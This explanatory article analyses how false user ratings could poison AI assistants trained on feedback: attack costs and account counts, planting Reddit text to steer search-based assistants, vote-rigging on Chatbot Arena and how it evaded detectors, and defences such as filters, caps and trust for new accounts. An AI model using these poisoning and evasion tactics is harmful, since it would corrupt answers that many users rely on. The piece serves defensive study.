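The estimate ranges from two accounts to half a million, depending on the assumptions, none of which is absurd. A company can narrow the range considerably because it knows its retention rate and how many ratings its users normally give. But it can find out how many false ratings are needed only by poisoning a test copy of its model. An outsider knows none of these figures and would have to allow a wide margin.

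Fifty ratings per account is already a lot. The Google developers gave about half a rating each in nine weeks. At that rate, an attacker would need about 20,000 accounts to submit 10,000 ratings in the same period. To get 200 false ratings into training, a single user would have to submit 200 if the company kept every rating, but about 20,000 if it kept 1 per cent.

An attacker has to submit extra ratings to allow for chance. If the company keeps 1 per cent of ratings at random, 10,000 submissions produce 100 training examples on average, but fewer than 100 nearly half the time. To be about 98 per cent sure of getting at least 100, the attacker would have to submit roughly 12,200.

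Randomly discarding 99 per cent of all feedback leaves the attacker's share of the data unchanged but cuts the number of false ratings to about a hundredth. Random sampling therefore helps a defender if the number of false ratings matters more than their share.

For the same reason, a large user base can protect against attackers even if they need only a fixed number of examples in training. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 ratings in each update, and an attacker needs 100 of them. If users submit 1 million ratings, the company keeps 10 per cent, so the attacker must submit 1,000. If users submit 10 million, it keeps 1 per cent, and the attacker must submit 10,000. A company that trains on every rating it receives doesn't get this protection, because the attacker only has to submit 100 however much honest feedback there is.

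### Rare questions and obscure films

The number of false ratings an attacker needs depends more on how many honest ratings cover the same subject than on the size of the training set, just as an attack on a film recommender depends more on the number of ratings for the target film than on the size of the site. Suppose a training set contains a million honest ratings and an attacker adds 100 false ones, about 0.01 per cent of the total. If one honest rating in 100,000 concerns a particular software library, the set contains about ten of them, and the false ratings outnumber them ten to one. For a subject that accounts for one honest rating in 1,000, the set contains about 1,000 honest ratings, ten times the number of false ones.

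The comparison with films has limits. A recommender that relies only on ratings has almost no information about an unrated film, so the first few ratings have a strong influence. An assistant has usually learned something about a subject before any user rates an answer, so it can resist false ratings even on a rare question, as Zephyr mostly did when it answered freely about the invented animal.

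It's also harder to decide which honest ratings to count. A rating of *Titanic* applies to that film, but a rating of one programming answer may also affect answers to related questions. Honest feedback on secure connections in general may or may not protect users of a little-known library. An operator could count the honest ratings for each subject to find where there are the fewest to counter false ones, but the count would be only a rough guide until the operator tested how much feedback on one question changes the answers to others.

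## Estimating what an attack costs and who would pay for it

An attacker who needs 200 accounts also needs a reason to pay for them. For someone who wants money, an attack is worth trying when

p × V > A + R + q × F

Here p is the chance that the attack works, V is what success would be worth to the attacker, A is the cost of the accounts, and R is the cost of submitting the ratings. The last term is the expected penalty, the chance q of getting caught multiplied by the loss F that would follow. If the costs on the right add up to $1,000, success must be worth more than $2,000 when the attack works half the time, and more than $20,000 when it works one time in 20.

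| Term | Recommender or review site | Assistant trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | The attacker can often watch the item's rating or position change | Depends on filters, sampling and training that the attacker can't see |
| V, value of success | Extra sales of one item | Changed answers for everyone who asks about the subject |
| A, accounts | Phone verification, sometimes a history of real activity | Phone verification, sometimes a subscription |
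| R, ratings | Anything from a click to the price of the product | Writing a prompt, waiting for the answer and rating it |
| q × F, expected penalty | Deleted reviews, a banned shop, civil penalties | Discarded ratings, banned accounts |

Some attackers don't want money. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google anti-abuse researcher, reports that users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the app stores. These attackers work unpaid and value the damage itself, so raising the cost of an attack deters them less than it deters a business.

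### What a fake review costs on Amazon

Product reviews provide the clearest evidence of what businesses will pay. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The assistants identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, and the researchers then tracked each product's reviews and sales on Amazon.

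Sellers asked people to buy the product and post a five-star review, then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of the products, they also offered a commission, averaging $6.24. They accepted only reviewers in the United States who had reviewed products before. They typically asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting, and to find the product by searching instead of following a link, so that the purchase would look natural.

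Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. For each fake review the seller gives away the product ($15) and covers the sales tax ($1.64), PayPal's fee ($0.73) and Amazon's 8 per cent commission ($2), a total of about $19.37. An honest sale earns the seller $8 after Amazon's commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the same product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37, an honest sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. In general:

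extra sales needed = (1 − m + t + f + c) ÷ (m − c)

Here m is the seller's margin before Amazon's commission, t the sales tax, f PayPal's fee and c the commission, all as fractions of the price. The price cancels out, so fake reviews suit products with a high markup, which cost little to make compared with what they sell for. The formula leaves out penalties, and the number of extra sales a review brings in depends on the product.

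It also explains why sellers rarely buy bad reviews for their competitors. They would have to pay full price for the competitor's product, and the customers the competitor lost might go to any of many other sellers. An assistant's users don't have to buy anything before they rate an answer, so a thumbs-down costs an attacker no more than a thumbs-up.

### What the sellers got for their money

In the weeks after recruiting began, the products received almost twice as many reviews per week, and their weekly average rating rose by about 0.11 stars. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The increase in sales doesn't show that the reviews worked, because the paid reviewers' own purchases count as sales, and many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time.

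In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which allowed a better test. The sellers of 74 of the products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time, so they got little benefit from the reviews. For comparison, He and colleagues used 1,307 products whose sellers had started at other times. Sellers in both groups had recruited reviewers, so the difference between the groups should mostly reflect the surviving reviews.

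The measure was Amazon's sales rank, where 1 is the best-selling product. Relative to the unlucky group, the other products' rank numbers fell by about 31 per cent, which means they sold more. (The paper gives 45.5 per cent, but its coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale works out at 31.) The result is strong evidence that fake reviews raise sales, but it doesn't show how many sellers made a profit.

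Weekly ratings fell back to their old level within two to four weeks, and sales dropped once the sellers stopped recruiting. The share of one-star reviews then rose, especially for new products, which suggests that many buyers felt misled.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. The average recruiting campaign lasted 23 days, and half ended within about six. The seller had usually made the extra sales by the time the reviews disappeared, so even accurate detection does little to reduce V when it comes that late.

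The sellers who paid for fake reviews on Amazon mostly had products with an established reputation. When the researchers first saw them recruiting, the typical product already had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars, and only 8 per cent had no reviews. Obscure films were the easiest targets in the MovieLens experiments, but an operator that guarded only its newest items would have missed most of these sellers.

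### How much the law adds to the cost

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from rewarding customers only for positive reviews. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*.

A penalty of that size could deter sellers even if they rarely got caught. If each fake review of the $25 product brought in five extra sales, it would earn the seller $40 and cost about $19, for a profit of about $21. A one in 2,600 chance of paying the maximum penalty would, on average, cancel that profit.

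But enforcement has been slow. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, followed by the first cases the next spring. TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed made children taller, had allegedly used reviews by its own employees and rewarded customers for five-star ones. The company and its two principals must pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*, but the case also concerned the health claims, so the payment isn't for fake reviews alone. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which had allegedly invented local repair firms and posted five-star reviews for them.

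The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two more cases that followed in October. Digital Forensics allegedly paid rideshare drivers to photograph its paperwork in different places, so that reviews would seem to come from customers around the country. The FTC used the rule against Digital Forensics but not against GovAssist, a passport service whose good reviews it also called fake. The fake-review provisions apply only to people who write, create, buy or sell the reviews, and the GovAssist complaint doesn't identify who did.

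These are few cases for such a large market. In 2020 the Facebook groups carried about 13,000 requests for reviews a day, though that counts some sellers more than once. Most of the sellers the researchers could trace were in China, where a US penalty would be harder to collect.

The FTC's review rule may not apply to feedback on assistants. Its definition of a consumer review, quoted in full in DiResta's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Warning Letters Target A Digital Marketplace Cornerstone*, covers evaluations published on a site that collects and displays them. A thumbs-up goes privately to the company that runs the assistant, so it seems to fall outside that definition. This is an interpretation of the wording, not a legal ruling, and an attacker might still break other laws, such as those against fraud. But a company shouldn't count on the review rule to deter attackers.

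The company could ban the accounts, but the attacker may have paid very little for them. Punishing whoever benefits would also be risky. Bursztein describes many cases in which attackers promoted other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get an innocent party penalized.

### The price of an account

Many services require a code sent by text message to open an account. Other businesses rent out throwaway phone numbers to receive those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of such verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

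The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. WhatsApp, which shows a user's phone number to other people, was the most expensive at $1.02. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

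Those prices cover only the phone verification. A new account has no history, and the operator may also check its device, internet address or behaviour. The Amazon sellers preferred to give their products away to real customers, because Amazon was more likely to filter out reviews by bots and cheap foreign workers. So an attack can still be expensive when verification is cheap.

We can now put prices on the earlier estimates of how many accounts and ratings an attack might need. Suppose a verification for an assistant costs the same as one for Amazon, and each rating costs $0.05, the pay for 20 seconds of work at $9 an hour. The last column is for a company that trains only on feedback from subscribers, who pay $20 for a month. All of these are assumptions except the Amazon price.

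| Case | Accounts | Ratings submitted | Cost with free accounts | Cost with subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything favours the attacker | 2 | 1,000 | $50 | $90 |
| Starting case | 200 | 10,000 | $524 | $4,524 |
| Harder behaviour to teach | 10,000 | 500,000 | $26,200 | $226,200 |
| Everything favours the company | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | $310,000 | $10,310,000 |

In the starting case, phone verifications cost $24 out of $524, so doubling their price would raise the total by less than 5%. Requiring a subscription makes the attack almost nine times as expensive, but the company learns nothing from free users. An attacker who scripted the prompts and clicks could pay much less than $0.05 per rating, but would risk looking automated.

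### What a changed answer is worth

An attack on an assistant can change the answers that every user gets, but its value is limited because only the people who ask about the subject see the difference, and most of them won't act on it.

If 20,000 people a month ask an assistant to recommend software for some task, and false ratings raise the share of answers recommending one product from 10 to 20 per cent, that product gets 2,000 extra recommendations a month. If 2 per cent of those lead to a purchase, the seller makes 40 extra sales. These are worth $320 a month if the profit on each sale is $8, or $8,000 if it is $200.

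In the starting case, accounts are free and the attack has a one in ten chance of success, so success has to be worth more than $5,240. To break even, the seller who makes $8 per sale would need the change to last about 16 months, while the one who makes $200 would need less than three weeks. As on Amazon, the businesses that earn the most on each additional sale have the most reason to cheat.

### Waiting for the next update

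An attacker would find it much harder to estimate the chance of success on an assistant than on a recommender. When Yang, Gong and Cai attacked YouTube's recommendations, they could see from the public lists which videos had moved. Someone who rates an assistant's answers usually gets no sign that the company has used the ratings, and may have to wait weeks for a new model.

If half of the assistant's answers now contain the false claim, the attacker can find out by asking a few questions. The attacker learns much less from a failure, because the company may have filtered out the ratings or left them out of a random sample, or there may have been too few. Even an apparent success could be a coincidence, since an update changes many things at once.

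If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the company updates its model once a month, the attacker needs ten attempts on average, which takes ten months. The first ten attempts would all fail about 35 per cent of the time. This delay rules out attacks with a deadline, such as spreading a false rumour about a firm's results before the firm publishes them. A product that updates within hours, as Cursor's does, largely removes the delay.

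Bursztein recommends this kind of delay for systems that detect abuse. He advises operators to tell people who probe a system as little as possible, as late as possible. Companies that update their assistants in batches get some of this protection without planning it.

### When attackers did try to corrupt a system's training

Attackers may send false feedback on a large scale when it is worth money and the results are easy to see, as spammers have done with Gmail. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter has learned between spam and legitimate mail. Spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

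He doesn't say how many accounts the spammers used or whether any of the attempts worked, but they kept trying, so they presumably thought it was worth the expense. They had an easier task than someone attacking an assistant, because a spammer can open a Gmail account, send it a message and see which folder it lands in. Spammers also benefit directly from every message that gets through, without having to wait for someone to ask the right question.

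The best-known case with a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. The users spent time but no money, and they saw the results immediately. However, some of the posts came from people telling Tay to repeat their words, which doesn't require it to learn. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will try to corrupt a chatbot for fun, but weaker evidence that they can poison its training.

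Neither case involved ratings of a language model's answers. Gmail is the closer precedent, because the spammers sent false feedback through the same button honest users used, and the filter learned from it. But a spam filter sorts messages into two categories, and moving the boundary between them is simpler than teaching an assistant a particular answer.

### Planting text instead

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a business that wants an assistant to recommend its product can put its claims on web pages the assistant is likely to find, instead of submitting ratings.

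Companies already appear to be doing this. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports on r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been posting there covertly so that chatbots would pick up their claims. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. This is their account of the sellers' motives, and it doesn't show how many chatbot answers changed.

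Experiments provide evidence that the method can work. In the preprint *Deep-research agents can be poisoned via user-generated content*, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University tested AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Planting as few as 13 words was often enough to change what the systems wrote, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A Reddit comment of that length takes a few seconds to write, according to Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*. But the system still has to retrieve the comment, and on a busy subject it may find many other pages first.

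Almost every term of the break-even condition favours an attacker who plants text. One account and one comment may be enough. Unlike an attacker who can only submit ratings, this attacker chooses the exact words. They also don't have to wait for training, can check the result by asking the assistant a question, and may influence several companies' products with the same comment.

So a rating attack has to be more profitable than planting comments to be the better choice. Suppose success is worth $10,000 and each method has a one in ten chance of succeeding. The rating attack in the starting case costs $524, so its expected profit is $476. If planting comments costs $50, its expected profit is $950. The attacker could do both, but if the comments have already changed the answers, the ratings add little.

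Planted text therefore probably makes rating attacks a poor investment for promoting a product, at least on assistants that search the web. Rating attacks may still be worth the money in some cases, because false ratings leave no public trace and their effect on the model lasts until further training changes it. Moderators can delete a planted comment, by contrast, and an assistant that cites its sources shows users where the claim came from.

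Planted text also can't affect an answer if the assistant doesn't retrieve it. A tool that completes code as a programmer types may never search the web, and a habit such as leaving out a security check can appear in many programs unrelated to any particular page. In the experiment on Zephyr, false ratings were also most effective at teaching that kind of habit. But code that skips the certificate check is useful only to an attacker who can also intercept the program's connections, which rules out most people with a grudge or something to sell. Criminals and intelligence services that already have that access are more plausible buyers, and an attack costing a few thousand dollars would be cheap for them even if it usually failed.

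## Detecting coordinated false feedback

Cost won't deter every attacker, so a company also needs to find and discard false ratings before training. Recommender operators have the same problem, and researchers have developed detectors that look for accounts whose ratings differ from most users' or are suspiciously similar to one another.

### Distance from the average

A fake profile usually has to rate its target very differently from most people, or it would have little effect. One of the oldest detectors, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures these differences:

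RDMA = (1/N) × Σ ( |r − a| ÷ n )

Here N is the number of films the user has rated, r is the user's rating of a film, a is the film's average rating, and n is the number of ratings it has. The sum covers every film the user has rated. Dividing by n gives extra weight to disagreements about obscure films, which are often easier to promote. Here is an invented example:

| Film | Average rating | Number of ratings | Honest user | Fake profile |
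|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3.0 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3.5 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| D (target) | 2.0 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

- **Honest user:** (1/100 + 1/50 + 0.5/100 + 1/10) ÷ 4 = 0.034
- **Fake profile:** (0 + 0 + 0.5/100 + 3/10) ÷ 4 = 0.076

The fake profile's score is more than twice as high. Without the division by n, the two profiles would have the same score, because both differ from the averages by 0.875 stars per film.

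In practice, the operator calculates the averages from data that already includes the fakes. If ten fake profiles give film D five stars and spread their other ratings widely, the film has 20 ratings and an average of 3.5. The fake profile's score drops to 0.020 and the honest user's to 0.015, so the size of a large attack makes it harder to detect.

The formula also penalizes unusual tastes. Suppose someone rates four obscure films, each with ten ratings, and differs from the average by one star each time. Their score is 0.1, which is higher than the fake profile's score even when that is calculated using the averages from before the attack.

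### Accounts that resemble each other

If a program creates fifty fake profiles from the same list of average film ratings, the profiles will be similar. An operator can check how closely each profile correlates with its nearest neighbours. Real people usually agree with their neighbours only in part, so near-perfect agreement is suspicious. Very low similarity can also be suspicious, since a profile full of random scores resembles nobody's. *Shilling Attack Detection* proposes using filler ratings to find clusters of fake profiles.

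Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main patterns in a table of ratings, such as a tendency for people who like one group of films to dislike another. A detector can then measure how strongly each user's ratings follow these patterns and flag the users who follow them least. These should include fake profiles padded with ratings copied from each film's average, because those ratings don't reflect any particular taste.

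Other detectors look for groups of accounts that act together. For example, a film that normally gets two ratings a week might get 30 five-star ratings in two days. Each account may look ordinary, but the operator can check whether the same accounts have also rated other items together. Popular items are weak evidence of coordination, because many unrelated users rate them. *IndirectAD* (2025) lists newer detectors that use neural networks to analyze the order of a user's actions, or to treat accounts as more suspicious if they rated the same items as a suspicious account.

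Attackers can easily disguise their timing, however, as the Amazon sellers did by asking reviewers to wait before posting. A new release can also bring a burst of honest ratings.

### How many fake profiles the detectors find

The survey by Wang and colleagues explains that early attacks followed fixed recipes, so defenders could detect them once they had worked out the patterns. Attackers then moved to more sophisticated methods, including neural networks that generate realistic profiles. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested six detectors against both kinds of attack. The table gives the results for random profiles and three kinds of generated ones.

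| Detector | Needs examples labelled real or fake | Random profiles found | Generated profiles found | Honest profiles flagged in the tests with generated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Yes | 91% | 90–91% | 5–6% |
| CoDetector | Yes | 85% | 84–85% | 12–14% |
| DegreeSAD | Yes | 63% | 63% | 16% |
| SemiSAD | A few | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PCA | No | 0% | 3–6% | 1–2% |
| FAP | No | Published figures inconsistent | 18–34% | Under 1% |

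BayesDetector seems to work well even against realistic profiles, but it learned from labelled examples, which an operator facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have. The detectors that needed no labels missed most of the generated profiles. One of these, PCA, also missed every random profile, so the realism of the generated profiles doesn't fully explain its poor results.

The tests also made the detectors that needed labels look more reliable than they would be in use. Their published scores imply that about 39 per cent of the profiles in their tests were fake, compared with about 5 per cent in the tests of PCA and FAP. About 91 per cent of the profiles that BayesDetector flagged were fake. If 1 per cent of all profiles were fake and its error rates stayed the same, only about one in seven of the profiles it flagged would be fake.

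An attacker may also accept a weaker effect to be harder to detect, as in the matrix factorization attack whose fake users imitated real users' choices of films. The *RecAD* results don't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knew which one the operator used and designed profiles to avoid it.

### What an assistant's provider can see

Most of these methods need many people to rate the same item. If only one person has rated an answer, the average is that person's own rating, so the deviation is zero. Many accounts also lack a usable profile, because most users rate few answers or none. A provider could compare ratings of different answers on the same subject, but the ratings may differ because one answer was better.

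Unlike a film site, the assistant's provider can see the prompt and the rest of the conversation, and often the account's age, device and payment method. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker's prompt contained the false statement, which the model repeated and the attacker then approved. A rating of text that the user dictated is weak evidence of what the model should say to anyone else, so the provider would have reason to discard it even if the user meant no harm.

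A filter could measure how much of an answer's wording already appears in the prompt. High overlap wouldn't prove an attack, because it would also occur when someone asks an assistant to correct the spelling in a letter. Searching for particular phrases would be less reliable, because an attacker can vary the wording. Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings of their prompt, and a mixture worked about as well as a single one in forced-choice tests and slightly better in open-ended ones.

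Nobody appears to have published a test of a filter for dictated answers. More general filters have done badly on other kinds of poisoned data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers mixed 100 poisoned training examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and had three text detectors flag the most unusual 2 per cent. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that at least one statistical detector flagged poisoned preference pairs for an image generator less often than it flagged clean pairs.

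In both studies, the attackers had more control over the content than an ordinary rater has. A prompt that dictates the answer may be easier to recognize, but only an experiment on rating data could show that.

Some harmful feedback comes from real people acting alone. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* shows a conversation in which a user gave positive feedback after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A search for fake or coordinated accounts would miss that feedback, but checking the answer's content might catch it.

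### Judging the user as well as the rating

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied whether a company should judge each piece of feedback separately or consider everything a user has submitted (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. A model trained on all the labels misclassified 31 per cent of the test messages, compared with 4 per cent when there were no trolls.

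The filters trained a model on part of the data and checked whether its predictions agreed with the labels on the rest.

| What the filter removed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| Individual labels that disagreed with the model | 19% |
| All labels from users who often disagreed | 23% |
| All labels from the worst users, and individual labels from the others | 12% |
| Exactly the trolls' wrong labels | 8% |

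Removing whole users did worse than removing individual labels because trolls' labels were sometimes right. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone. However, only 54 per cent of the labels the combined filter removed came from trolls, so it also discarded many useful ones.

A gentler method gives each label a score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the model's estimate of how likely the label is to be right, and g is the average estimate for the same user's other labels. If α is 0.5, a label with an estimate of 0.6 scores 0.75 when the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 when they average 0.2. On messages from BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot, a version of this method identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

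One kind of troll, the "gaslight troll", sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize, and labelled them all safe. Against these trolls, no filter did better than training on all the data, and the combined filter raised the error rate from 21 to 28 per cent. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind for the model to learn from. Someone who falsely rates answers about an obscure software library might be hard to filter out for the same reason.

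The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used 200 training examples and a small classifier. It also had about ten labels per user, far more than most users of an assistant provide, so a method based on users' histories would work best there against the accounts that rate most often.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Some of the most relevant tests of detectors come from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the same kind of formula that reward models use to turn scores into win probabilities. False votes change a model's rank but not its parameters, so these tests don't show that votes can poison a model.

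Voting-based leaderboards hide models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) shows that a chosen model can be recognized from its answers with over 95 per cent accuracy. The paper then uses a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes to estimate how many false votes are needed to manipulate the rankings.

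| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs to submit many more prompts than votes because the site rarely selects the target model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. The rating formula rates all the models together, so even a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank. In an idealized simulation with 20,000 extra votes, voting on every pair raised the target about 10 places on average, while voting only when the target appeared raised it about 4. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the gain was 3 to 5 places.

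*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) reports that the number of false votes needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. In this respect, a ranking is more like a film's average rating than a language model, since 250 poisoned documents corrupted language models regardless of the size of the dataset.

### How voters avoided the detectors

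Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a detector that calculates how likely a user's votes would be if the user had ordinary preferences. As a simplified example, suppose a model normally wins half of its comparisons and the detector flags any account whose votes have a probability below 1 per cent. An honest voter would choose the model seven times out of seven with a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, so the detector would flag an account with that record. Five out of five has a probability of about 3 per cent, so an attacker could avoid detection by casting fewer votes from each account.

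The detector identified attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases easily avoided detection. To counter this, the researchers tried publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, so that anyone who followed the ratings would vote differently from ordinary users. Adding more noise made the attackers easier to detect but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

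Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Suspending repetitive voters:** This removed 80 per cent of the gain made by attackers who abstained whenever the target was absent. Attackers could avoid it by voting at random instead.
- **Comparing each user with ordinary voters:** This detected one version of the attack on every pair. When those attackers cast about 20 per cent of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent and they lost less than 15 per cent of their gain.
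- **Discarding surprising votes:** The filter dropped any vote against a model expected to win more than 70 per cent of the time. The target still rose by 6 or 7 places.

The third defence would also discard many honest votes. If one model normally wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with another, the filter would ignore the quarter of honest votes that go to the other model.

Fleisig and colleagues describe an attack that needs no false votes. An attacker submits the kind of prompts the target model handles well, such as questions in a particular language, and then votes honestly. In their simulation, adding Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. They suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight to limit this effect. They also suggest checking for voters whose choices always help one model, but they didn't test this and expect it to work less well when a group divides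 the votes among its members.

All these attacks were simulated, and Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard. The site already had bot protection and rate limits, which the simulations didn't include. But its operator can estimate how often each model should win, whereas an assistant's provider usually has no expected result for a particular answer, so false feedback to an assistant may be harder to detect.

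### Why most flagged users would be honest

Huang, Nasr and colleagues set their detector to flag an honest voter 1 per cent of the time. Even at that low rate, most of its alarms on a large service could be false.

Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000,000 raters are attackers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users gives these results:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
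|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Honest users | 999,800 | 9,998 | 989,802 |

Only 180 of the 10,178 flagged users, or 1.8 per cent, are attackers. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 5,550 honest users.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates, it would leave 162 attackers and about 100 honest users as suspects, so 62 per cent of the suspects would be attackers. The improvement would be smaller if both checks flagged unusual opinions, because the same honest people would tend to fail both.

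A detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be useful if the consequences for them are mild. Banning everyone flagged would punish almost 10,000 innocent people. If the company instead only leaves their ratings out of training, it loses about 1 per cent of its honest feedback and stops 90 per cent of the attackers. In the starting case of the earlier cost estimate, an attacker would then need ten times as many accounts and ratings, which would raise the cost from $524 to $5,240.

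### The cost to unusual users

A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users will flag some groups more often than others. Suppose 20,000 of a million honest raters write in a less common language, and the detector flags 10 per cent of them, or 2,000 people. If it flags about 0.8 per cent of everyone else, the overall rate is still 1 per cent, but 20 per cent of the false alarms come from this small group. A company that checks only the overall rate won't notice the disparity.

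If a detector mistakenly removes honest ratings in a language with little feedback, the assistant would learn even less from the people who use it. An attacker who gets past the detector would also have fewer honest ratings to outweigh in that language, so the detector could make some attacks easier.

Specialists who correctly reject a popular answer may also look like attackers, and students who all try the prompt their teacher suggested may look like a coordinated group. The *RecAD* and Meta studies measured how much honest data their filters discarded, but not which kinds of users it came from.

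A company can check whether it is flagging genuine users by reviewing samples of flagged accounts by hand and comparing the error rates across languages and subjects. It can also require evidence of coordination, such as a payment card shared by dozens of accounts or the same dictated answer in many conversations, before discarding ratings only because they go against the majority. Requiring this evidence would protect most specialists' ratings, but it would miss attackers who keep their accounts separate and write each prompt differently.

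## Limiting how much any one user can change

Some attackers will get past a company's detectors. Even without knowing which accounts are fake, the company can still limit how much each account can change. These limits also apply to honest users, so the company loses some useful feedback.

### Caps on each account

The simplest limit is a cap on how many ratings one account can contribute to each update. The earlier estimates started with an attacker who had to submit 10,000 ratings, 50 from each account. The table applies the same prices to lower caps.

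| Ratings allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost with free accounts | Cost with subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | $524 | $4,524 |
| 25 | 400 | $548 | $8,548 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $620 | $20,620 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $740 | $40,740 |

A cap on how much each user can change can't stop an attacker who is able to buy more accounts. Halving the cap doubles the number of accounts needed, but that hardly matters to an attacker who pays 12 cents for each one. Cutting the cap from 50 to 5 raises the cost of an attack by 41 per cent when the service offers free accounts, and ninefold when each account needs a subscription.

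Most honest users would never notice a cap of five, since the Google developers averaged about half a rating each over nine weeks. It would mainly affect the few people who rate a lot, such as a translator who corrects dozens of answers in a language that few other users speak. A company could instead cap ratings per subject. With a limit of two, the translator could still rate answers on many subjects, while an attacker who needed 10,000 ratings about one software library would need 5,000 accounts. This works only if the company sorts conversations into subjects correctly, and an attacker might try to disrupt that sorting.

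Products that learn from behaviour need another kind of cap, because a programmer who makes 273 completion requests a day would reach a limit of five within minutes. The company could instead give each account a fixed total weight per update and divide it among the account's signals.

### Why new accounts have to earn trust

An attacker who loses an account can open another. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how cooperation changes when people can do this freely. Their model is a game that pairs players at random in each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, neither gets anything. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

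When players can't change their names, they can all cooperate indefinitely by punishing anyone who defected in the previous round. When they can change names freely, a player can defect, collect 2 points, and return as an apparent newcomer whom the others trust. In theory, the players could deter this by never cooperating again after a single defection. In practice, one malicious player or one accidental click would then end cooperation permanently.

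Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly for a while. This makes a new identity worth less than an old one with a good record. It also hurts honest newcomers, and the proof shows that this harm is unavoidable as long as players can freely take new names.

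The theorem doesn't apply directly to assistants because the game doesn't involve ratings, but the incentive is similar. If a new account's ratings count as much as an old one's, a banned attacker loses only the price of a new account. Giving a new account's ratings little or no weight at first is the equivalent of making newcomers pay dues.

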